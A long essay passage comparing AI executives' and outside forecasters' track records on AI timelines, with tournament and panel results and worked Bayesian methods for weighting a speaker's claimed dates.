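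Altman has also admitted to the opposite error, expecting change too soon. The headline of Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of an August 2026 interview, reports his admission that he had misjudged several things and that AI was not changing the world so quickly. He therefore seems to have predicted milestones in revenue and mathematics too late and AI's wider effects too early.

Schrittwieser, a company researcher, was also too cautious in his prediction about eight-hour days. These cases show that insiders can underestimate the pace of progress, but not how often they do, because the cases were chosen for being underestimates. A list of the most prominent missed predictions is just as selective.

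### The 2022 tournament

Outsiders' forecasts are easier to score because organizers asked many people the same questions in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

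Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
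| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. By Greenblatt's measure, the experts would have won about 6 bits from the superforecasters over the four questions, whereas a skeptic would have won a little over one bit from Amodei when AI failed to write 90% of the code on time. On the Olympiad question alone, a forecaster who gave even odds would have won 4.4 bits from the superforecasters. The four results shouldn't count as four separate lessons, however, because all four were affected by language models improving faster than people expected.

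Experts' date forecasts show the same error. In 2022, experts expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. It took about three years instead of about eight, a stretch factor of roughly 0.4.

The experts' advantage may come more from optimism about their own field than from knowledge of it. Climate technology specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People close to a technology, possibly including AI executives, seem to expect it to advance quickly, which makes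 them look well informed when it does.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is partly due to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecaster who gives executives less weight could shift that weight to a trend line instead of a panel.

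### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Some members may therefore work at AI companies, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

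The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress on questions that already have answers. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, joined it in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July.

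The most striking miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results came out, so the progress expected to take five years took a few weeks at most.

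A reader of that post objected that the problem set was tiny. It had 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three in total, and none had solved more than one. The median expert was therefore wrong by about three problems, which is weak evidence of AI's general ability. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems if the set was the same.

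Todd's explanation of his own errors probably applies to others. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points. Under steady progress they tend to multiply at first, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points a year to a score of 2% will be far too low within a few years.

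Cotra made the first of these errors too, in the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and Cotra added only a little for the possibility of faster growth. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people longer than eight hours. Cotra then raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours. It may stay unclear whether that revision was an improvement, because METR has found longer horizons increasingly hard to measure.

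LEAP's members have also revised their views. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months before. Their forecasts already reflect part of the correction for 2025, so a forecaster who now shifts weight from executives to the panel would be wrong to shorten the panel's timelines by the full error of that year.

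### One milestone, five forecasts

Insiders and outsiders mostly forecast different things. The best exception is mathematics, where several insiders and outsiders predicted when AI would solve a major open problem or do something close to it. Those predictions can be compared with the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median of over 1,000 | December 2024 | About 2054 |
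| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year |
| LEAP experts, median | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd | Before the result | 7% chance by December 2027 |

The researchers, all of whom had published at top AI conferences, were the furthest off. The question was about an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem, and the event took 21 months instead of the roughly 29 years they forecast, a stretch factor of 0.06. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes an earlier round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents and took considerable care to avoid and measure bias. A careful survey can represent researchers' opinions well even if researchers are poor forecasters.

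LEAP's forecast of 60% by 2040 was better but still low, equivalent to about 6% for 2026 if the chance was the same each year. Its test was also easier to meet, because it counted AI that substantially helped people solve a problem.

OpenAI's forecast was too late, but closer than the panel's or the researchers'. Anyone who dismissed its 2028 date as marketing and used the researchers' median instead would have moved their estimate 26 years in the wrong direction. Schmidt's forecast was the most accurate. It was about two months early if Navier–Stokes is the test, though Marcus had called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt no longer runs an AI company, so his success is better evidence for trusting optimists than for trusting executives.

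One event isn't enough to rank company insiders against outside forecasters, and mathematics is where AI surprised people most. Mathematical answers are also relatively easy to check, which favors anyone who expected fast progress on checkable tasks.

### Outsiders who were nearly right

Some outsiders forecast benchmarks well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's survey forecasts of where AI would be at the end of 2025. The newsletter AI Digest had recruited them, mostly through its readers and its posts on X.

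| Question | Value near the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

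The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The close forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck, because two errors nearly canceled out. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% in December 2024. The median forecast made before then was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

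Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents were roughly as uncertain as they should have been. On revenue, only 58% did. The revenue question gave an outdated figure, OpenAI's sales for August 2024, but Epoch estimates that applying the growth rates respondents had in mind to the correct figure would still have given at most $19 billion.

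These people may have done better than LEAP's experts partly because, unlike typical outsiders, they held views on general AI close to those of the executives. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Most of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years of it or less, which suggests that following the latest models closely was more useful than seniority. The group also had an easier year to forecast, since the fastest rises came in 2026.

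How accurately respondents forecast benchmark scores had little to do with when they expected general AI. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it earlier, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think general AI is decades away if they believe benchmarks leave out much of what makes a worker useful.

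At least one outsider took seriously a scenario for 2025 that proved too fast. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than before but much too slow to reach eight hours by August. Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by the following February, about half a year later than in the fast scenario.

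Outside forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress over the past three years, but they may once have overestimated it. Open Philanthropy (2023) recounts a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users expected faster progress than occurred. If the bias has already changed direction once, it may do so again, and correcting the newest forecasts by the error of the past three years could overshoot.

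### Todd's six-to-18-month rule

Todd suggests correcting executives' timelines rather than ignoring them. He writes that anyone who had taken a company leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, which amounts to multiplying the stated time by 1 to 3.

The executive claims whose deadlines have passed fit the rule loosely. Altman's two claims fall within it, and Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code may too, with a factor of 2 to 4 at Anthropic. Amodei's claim about ASL-3 came true early, and Zuckerberg's claim has no grade.

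The remaining two claims are still unresolved. The rule holds for them if AI writes essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2028 and if AI smarter than any one human arrives by July 2029, counting from Musk's 2024 claim. The rule would already have failed if Amodei's 90% claim referred to the whole industry and AI has not yet reached that level.

The rule has two clear successes among the seven claims and no clear failure on the slow side, except on the broad reading of Amodei's words. That is decent support for a rule of thumb, but the rule gives a wide range. It leaves a year of uncertainty for a claim about the next six months and, if it applies to longer claims at all, six years for a claim about the next three years.

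Calling a forecast "only a little" too fast can also make it sound more accurate than it was. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's claim about agents as a miss, although it came true at OpenAI only about five months late. The site scores whether the event happened by the date, while Todd looks at how late it was. Todd's approach is more useful for deciding how to adjust a date. But a delay of five months or a year may have mattered a great deal to someone who had to act by the date, such as a company planning its hiring for 2025.

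Todd also has a stake in finding that the AI company leaders were nearly right. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the leaders' hype. But he publishes his own errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high, and most of his figures are easy to check.

A harder problem is that the two groups mostly forecast different things. Outsiders forecast benchmark scores and revenue, while the executive claims whose dates have passed are about code, agents, risk levels, research and general AI. Benchmark scores have been the fastest-moving part of AI, and workplace use has been among the slowest. Outsiders might have looked wise if they had given dates for AI writing 90% of all code. Executives might have looked too slow if they had given dates for FrontierMath scores, and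 OpenAI's forecast about discoveries suggests that they would have.

There is little evidence yet about which group forecasts general AI better. Gizmodo quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and experts gave 9%. These forecasts can't both look accurate for long, but neither has come due. The superforecasters' errors on benchmarks are some reason to think 1% is too low, but they don't show that Amodei's date is right, because a model can pass very hard tests and still fall well short of his description.

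Cautious forecasts have been most accurate on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. OpenAI had also predicted that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant". Respondents to the AI Digest survey even overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

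Outsiders deserve only modest credit for this, because predicting that GDP will not change much within two years is usually safe. The tournament showed how well a method does when it assumes no change. Outsiders also did not beat the executives here, since none of the seven claims that have come due was about GDP or total employment. Epoch's reviewer cites Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. That fits much of the evidence. The main counterexample is revenue, which exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts.

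### The pace of AI 2027

The fastest well-known forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It describes month by month how companies might automate their research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario includes many specific numbers, so the group can compare it with what happened. The group expresses the result as a pace relative to the scenario. At a pace of 65%, for example, changes that take 13 months in the scenario take 20 months in reality.

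*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified had risen by only 2.5 points by mid-2025, against 13 in the scenario. Coding time horizons were slightly ahead of a trajectory from Lifland and Kokotajlo's own model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

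By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. That is a stretch factor of 1.1 to 1.4, near the fast end of Todd's range. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario by September, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion annualized, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the leading company. But security at AI companies, the Chinese government's takeover of the country's AI projects, and public concern about AI were all well behind the scenario. Its largest numerical error was on public concern.

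Part of the increase from 65% may come from a change in what the authors counted. In August they dropped their older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, among which SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest to progress. They also grade their own predictions and choose how to average results as different as revenue and public opinion. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the pace from about 65% to 75% or more.

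The scenario also moved faster than some of its authors expected. It followed a path they considered especially likely, and such a path can reach a milestone before the date by which they would give it even odds. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030, years later than in the scenario. Averaging the authors' stated dates would therefore have produced a later forecast than taking the dates from their story.

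During 2026, outside forecasters found that they had also been underestimating progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents' coding ability had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for when a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would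 not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The estimate also measures how much AI is helping research, which can be ahead of the scenario while benchmarks and public concern are behind it.

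## What a few misses can show, with the calculations

The serving executives have two hits and four misses among the claims that can be graded, a record short enough for luck to matter. It is easier to calculate how much luck matters with an invented record, because nobody disputes the grades. Suppose six of an executive's claims have reached their deadlines and only one came true in time.

If the executive was right to give each of the six claims an even chance, and the claims are independent, all 64 possible sequences of hits and misses are equally likely. One sequence has no hits and six have exactly one, so the chance of one hit or none is 7 in 64, or about 11%, which is unlucky but not unusual. For any other probability p, the chance is (1 − p)^6 + 6p(1 − p)^5.

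| Probability meant for each claim | Expected hits out of six | Chance of one hit or none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 42% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 11% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0.16% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 0.006% |

What these misses show depends almost entirely on the probability the executive had in mind, which executives seldom state. An executive who meant 30% has done about as well as expected. If the executive meant 80%, a result like this should happen only about once in 600 tries, and a forecaster should conclude that the 80% was wrong.

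### Turning words into probabilities

Readers who have to supply the probability themselves disagree widely. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews studies in which people translated words like "likely" into numbers. People typically put "likely" at around 70%, but they differ more than most of them realize. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take the word to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. The executive's record would have had at most an 11% chance of happening under the first reading and at most 0.5% under the second.

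Official definitions of "likely" still leave a wide range of probabilities. NATO's scale for intelligence reports puts it at 60 to 90%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts it at 66 to 100%. Moving from the bottom of NATO's range to the top cuts the chance of one hit or none from 4.1% to 0.006%, a factor of about 700. Vaguer phrases leave even more room. In one of the studies Teigen cites, people's translations of "not certain" ran from 5% to 70%, and at 5% the executive's record would be slightly better than expected. The IPCC's scale doesn't define "could", though IPCC reports use the word repeatedly.

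Research on medical language finds the same spread. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies of how laypeople read such terms. "Very likely" averaged 84%, while the average for "common" ranged from 34% in one study to 71% in another. These figures come mostly from questions about diseases and side effects, so forecasters should not apply them to AI timelines. But they show that a grader who confidently reads an executive's "likely" as 80% is guessing. Publishing a numerical key may not help much, since readers often ignore such keys, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*.

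A grader can get around part of this by comparing the executive with a rival forecaster. A skeptic who gave each of the six claims a 30% chance would put the probability of exactly one hit at 30%, compared with 9.4% for an executive who meant 50% and 0.15% for one who meant 80%. On the scale Greenblatt used to score Amodei, the skeptic outscores the 50% executive by 1.7 bits and the 80% executive by 7.6 bits. Six claims are therefore enough to distinguish a speaker whose claims deserve 80% from one whose claims deserve 30%, but far too few to distinguish 50% from 30%.

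### Estimating a hit rate

A forecaster may prefer to ask how often this executive's claims come true, whatever probability the executive had in mind. The observed rate is one in six, or 17%, but a true rate of 10% or 40% could easily have produced the same record.

The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters that shows how plausible each possible hit rate is. Beta(1,1) is flat, so it suits a forecaster who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Each hit adds one to the first parameter and each miss adds one to the second, so one hit and five misses give Beta(2,6). Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, or 2/8, which is 25%. This is higher than the observed rate of 17% because the flat prior had a mean of 50% and six claims don't completely outweigh it.

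There is a 95% probability that the true hit rate for such claims lies between 4% and 58%, and a 6% probability that it is above 50%.

Other priors give different answers. A tutorial on repeated hits and misses for Stan, a statistical programming language, suggests reading a Beta prior as an imaginary earlier record. For example, a forecaster who started with a flat prior would hold Beta(5,5) after seeing four hits and four misses. The tutorial also points out that "flat" is ambiguous, because a prior that is flat in the hit rate isn't flat in its log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss). A prior flat in log-odds gives a posterior mean equal to the raw hit rate.

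| Prior | Curve after one hit and five misses | Mean hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in log-odds | Beta(1,5) | 17% | 0.5% to 52% |
| Flat in the hit rate | Beta(2,6) | 25% | 4% to 58% |
| As if after one hit and seven misses | Beta(3,13) | 19% | 4% to 40% |
| As if after four hits and four misses | Beta(6,10) | 38% | 16% to 62% |

A skeptic and an admirer can honestly reach estimates of 19% and 38% from the same six claims. More data would bring their estimates closer together. If ten of 60 claims had come true, the flat prior would give a mean of 18% and an interval of about 9% to 28%, but no AI executive has 60 graded claims.

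A hit rate also leaves out how late the misses were, which a forecaster needs to know to adjust a new date.

### Misses with a common cause

All these calculations assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely, which is rarely true of AI claims. If a new training method disappoints, models improve more slowly for a year, and claims about code, agents and general AI may all miss together.

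Suppose the executive meant 80% for each of the six claims, and 80% was correct. There is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each claim has a 95% chance of coming true, and a 25% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 35% chance, so the average is 80%. The chance of at most one hit in six is 32% when progress is slow and almost zero when it is fast. The overall chance is therefore about 8%, or 50 times the 0.16% for independent claims, because slow progress makes all six claims less likely to come true.

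If the errors in n claims have an average correlation of r, the claims carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent claims. Six claims with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent claims. The result never exceeds 1/r, so at the same correlation even a thousand claims would carry less information than two independent ones.

The formula follows from the error of an average. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that if individual forecasts have a mean squared error of σ², the average of k of them has an error of (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). If the forecasts were independent, their average would have an error of σ²/k, so correlation multiplies the error by 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as accurate. The pairs don't all have to be equally correlated.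 The formula holds on average across groups of forecasters with r as the average correlation, so a forecaster needs to estimate only r.

The correlation between forecasters' errors can be high. Diebold and colleagues applied the formula to a US survey of professional economists that has run since 1968. Errors in growth forecasts had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84, depending on how far ahead the economists were looking, and errors in inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.65. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 40 economists gives about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five forecasts instead of using one cut the squared error by 16%, and averaging 15 cut it by only 18%.

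This was known in outline by the 1980s. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a finding by Wilson that experts' errors had correlations of at least 0.67 in 93% of the studies tested. But correlation varies from case to case, and in that paper's own small panel, two of the three experts tended to err in opposite directions.

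With a correlation of 0.5, the six claims in the invented record count as only about 1.7 independent claims. Keeping the same share of hits gives 0.3 of a hit and 1.4 misses. With a flat prior, the mean hit rate becomes 35% and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 81%. Fractions of a claim are only an approximation, but the wide interval shows how little a forecaster would know.

Six claims are too few to measure the correlation, so forecasters have to estimate it by judging how far the claims depend on the same causes. Amodei's two missed claims about code came from one talk and depended on the same models at much the same companies, so they are close to one miss counted twice. A miss on code and a miss on general AI have less in common. The adjustment also applies to successes. If an executive's six claims all came true in one exceptionally fast year, they are weaker evidence of skill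 than six independent hits would be.

### Borrowing from other speakers' records

A forecaster with six claims from one executive can also use other executives' records. Complete pooling assumes that all the executives have the same hit rate and combines their claims. No pooling, the opposite extreme, estimates each executive's hit rate from that executive's claims alone. Partial pooling gives each executive a separate estimate but pulls it toward the group's average. The pull is stronger when the executive has few claims or when hit rates differ little across the group.

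A baseball example shows why this works. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used 18 players' batting averages after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Luck accounts for much of the difference between players over 45 at-bats, so Efron and Morris kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group's average, measured on a transformed scale. Their total squared error was 3.5 times smaller than if they had predicted that each player would keep his early average, and their predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

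Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He was batting .400, partial pooling predicted .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season, slightly closer to the raw figure. Efron and Morris had included him because his earlier seasons showed that he was unusually good. When they limited how far the method could move any one player's estimate, the prediction for Clemente improved to .334 or .351, depending on the limit.

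Suppose that 40% of executives' claims as a group come true, and that executives differ little enough for the group's rate to deserve the weight of ten claims. The executive with one hit in six then gets an estimate of (4 + 1)/(10 + 6), or 31%, instead of 17%. One with five hits in six gets 56% instead of 83%. An executive whose only claim missed gets 36% instead of 0%, so one bad miss should hardly change a forecaster's view of someone with no other record.

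The weight of ten claims is an assumption here. Given enough speakers, a forecaster could estimate it from how much their hit rates differ beyond what luck would produce, but the seven claims that have fallen due came from just four executives, too few for this. The result also depends on whether the forecaster moves an executive's estimate toward the average for other AI executives or for everyone who has predicted AI milestones. If there is good reason to think a speaker is an exception, as there was with Clemente, a forecaster should move that speaker's estimate less far toward the group average.

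### Weighting a claimed date

Forecasters can use hit rates to judge how likely a claim is to come true on time. To forecast when an event will happen, they have to combine the claimed date with a prior. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out a method that treats the expert's statement as data and updates on it by Bayes' rule. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that, before hearing the expert, the decision maker needs a view about what the expert would say for each possible true answer.

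A simple model of what an executive would say is

claimed date = true date + bias + noise.

The bias is the executive's usual error, which is negative if the dates are too early. The noise is the remaining error, which differs from claim to claim. The forecaster can only estimate the bias, and knows how uncertain that estimate is.

The forecaster first subtracts the estimated bias from the claimed date, which gives a corrected claim. The corrected claim can still be wrong because of the noise or because the estimate of the bias was off. If these two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The forecaster now has two bell curves for the true date, one from the prior and one from the corrected claim. *Combining Expert Judgments*, a sequel to Morris's paper, proves that for a single well-calibrated expert the right procedure is to multiply the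 two curves and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying two bell curves gives a third, centered on an average of their centers in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. The weight on the corrected claim is therefore

weight = s² / (s² + v² + u²),

where s is the standard deviation of the prior, v that of the noise and u that of the estimate of the bias.

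Suppose the prior centers on 2033 with a standard deviation of 4 years, which puts about a two-thirds chance on 2029 to 2037. An executive whose dates have usually been about 2 years too early says 2028, so the corrected claim is 2030. The noise in the executive's claims has a standard deviation of 4 years, and the estimate of the bias has a standard deviation of 3 years. The corrected claim gets a weight of 16/(16 + 16 + 9), or 0.39, so the forecast moves 39% of the way from 2033 to 2030, to about 2031.8. Its standard deviation falls from 4 years to 3.1. If the forecaster knew the bias exactly, the weight would be 16/32, or 0.5, and the forecast would be 2031.5.

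| Case | Corrected claim | Weight | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 2 years, uncertain by 3 | 2030 | 0.39 | 2031.8 | 3.1 years |
| Bias of 2 years, known exactly | 2030 | 0.50 | 2031.5 | 2.8 years |
| Bias of 2 years, uncertain by 10 | 2030 | 0.12 | 2032.6 | 3.7 years |
| Bias of zero, uncertain by 3 | 2028 | 0.39 | 2031.0 | 3.1 years |
| Bias of 8 years, uncertain by 3 | 2036 | 0.39 | 2034.2 | 3.1 years |

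This formula uses the estimated bias to correct the executive's date, and separately discounts the date for noise and for uncertainty about the bias. If either the noise or the uncertainty becomes very large, the weight approaches zero and the forecaster in effect ignores the executive.

In the last row of the table, an executive's early date makes the forecast later. If someone's dates usually run eight years early, a claim of 2028 suggests 2036, which is later than the prior. The arithmetic is correct, but few forecasters would trust an estimate of such a large bias enough to act on it, and raising the uncertainty brings the forecast back toward 2033.

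The 3 years of uncertainty about the bias is roughly what the invented record would give. If the errors were independent and 4 years each, six claims would fix the average error to within 4/√6, or 1.6 years. With a correlation of 0.5, the six claims would be worth only 1.7 independent claims, and the uncertainty would be 4/√1.7, or about 3.1 years. Correlation between past misses therefore increases the uncertainty about the bias, which lowers the weight on the new claim.

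Repeating the claim increases its weight only to a limited extent. Suppose the executive gives four separate estimates of the same event, which average 2028 and have independent noise. Averaging them cuts the variance of the noise from 16 to 4 but leaves the bias unchanged. The weight rises from 0.39 to 16/29, or 0.55. Even an unlimited number of estimates would raise it only to 0.64. The same limit applies to a group of executives who share a bias, perhaps because they talk to the same researchers and extrapolate the same charts.

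The forecaster can make similar adjustments to claims stated as probabilities instead of dates, like Legg's 50% for AGI within three years. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) distinguishes an expert's bias toward one outcome from overconfidence. The forecaster subtracts the bias, then moves an overconfident expert's probability toward a baseline. For example, if the baseline is 30% and the expert says 80%, halving the distance between them in log-odds gives about 57%.

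### Working in stretch factors

A bell curve over dates puts some probability on dates that have already passed. The prior in the example centers on a wait of seven years from 2026, with a standard deviation of four years, so about 4% of its probability falls before 2026, even though the event has not happened yet. A bell curve also treats a two-year delay as the same error whether the executive promised something in six months or in ten years.

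Using stretch factors avoids both problems. In logarithms, the stretch factor adds to the stated horizon instead of multiplying it:

log(actual wait) = log(stated horizon) + log(stretch factor).

This has the same form as the model for dates, with the average log stretch factor as the bias. Waits calculated this way are always positive. Logarithms also treat early and late errors evenly. If one event takes half the stated time and another takes twice the stated time, the ordinary average of their stretch factors is 1.25, which suggests that the speaker tends to be late. The average of the logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a stretch factor of 1, or no bias.

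In the worked case, the executive states a horizon of two years and the prior centers on seven. An event that arrives two years late on a two-year horizon takes twice as long as stated, a stretch factor of 2, so the corrected wait is four years, or 2030 as before. The spreads are now factors too. Suppose the prior is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, so that its middle two-thirds run from 3.5 to 14 years. Suppose also that the noise is a factor of 2 and that the forecaster knows the executive's usual stretch factor to within a factor of 1.7. With the logarithms of these factors, the formula again gives a weight of 0.39. The forecast is a wait of 5.6 years, close to the 5.8 in the first calculation, and its middle two-thirds run from about 3.3 to 9.7 years. The range now extends further on the late side than the early side, as it should for an event that could be delayed for decades but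 can't have happened already.

The two calculations agree because the correction was the same size in both. They would disagree on a claim with a longer horizon.

Claims that are still unfulfilled have to be treated differently, because the time they have taken so far is only a minimum. Suppose that in the invented record, the one hit came true exactly on time, three of the misses came true after 1.5, 2 and 3 times their stated horizons, and the other two have still not come true after 2 and 4 times theirs.

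A forecaster who leaves out the two unfulfilled claims gets a typical factor of 1.7, the geometric mean of the other four. This is too low because the worst misses are the most likely to be still unfulfilled, and so left out. Treating the unfulfilled claims' current factors of 2 and 4 as final gives 2.0, which is still too low. The right method is to try different values for the typical factor and, for each one, multiply the probability of the four known factors by the probability that the other two end up above 2 and above 4. The value with the highest product is the best estimate, which is about 2.4 if individual claims vary by a factor of 2 around the typical one. For a new claim with a two-year horizon, the corrected wait is then 4.8 years, rather than the 3.5 years estimated from the completed claims alone.

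This method can also use claims that haven't fallen due. If an executive promised something within four years and it hasn't happened after two, the stretch factor is above 0.5. That is slight evidence against the view that the executive is usually much too cautious. Including open claims doesn't favor either side, as it would in a count of hits and misses, because each one sets only a lower bound on the stretch factor until it comes true. The method assumes that every promised event eventually happens. If some never will, the forecaster needs a separate probability that an event never happens.

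A forecaster can still learn from the next date given by someone with one on-time result in six. Expressed as a stretch factor, that record means the person's events take a little over twice as long as promised.

### Counting the same claim twice

The weighting formula also assumes that the forecaster's prior is independent of the executive's claim. Few people who follow AI could say theirs is, because they read interviews with executives and surveys whose respondents read those interviews too. The LEAP panel also includes industry leaders. A prior of 2033 may already be several years earlier than it would have been without these influences.

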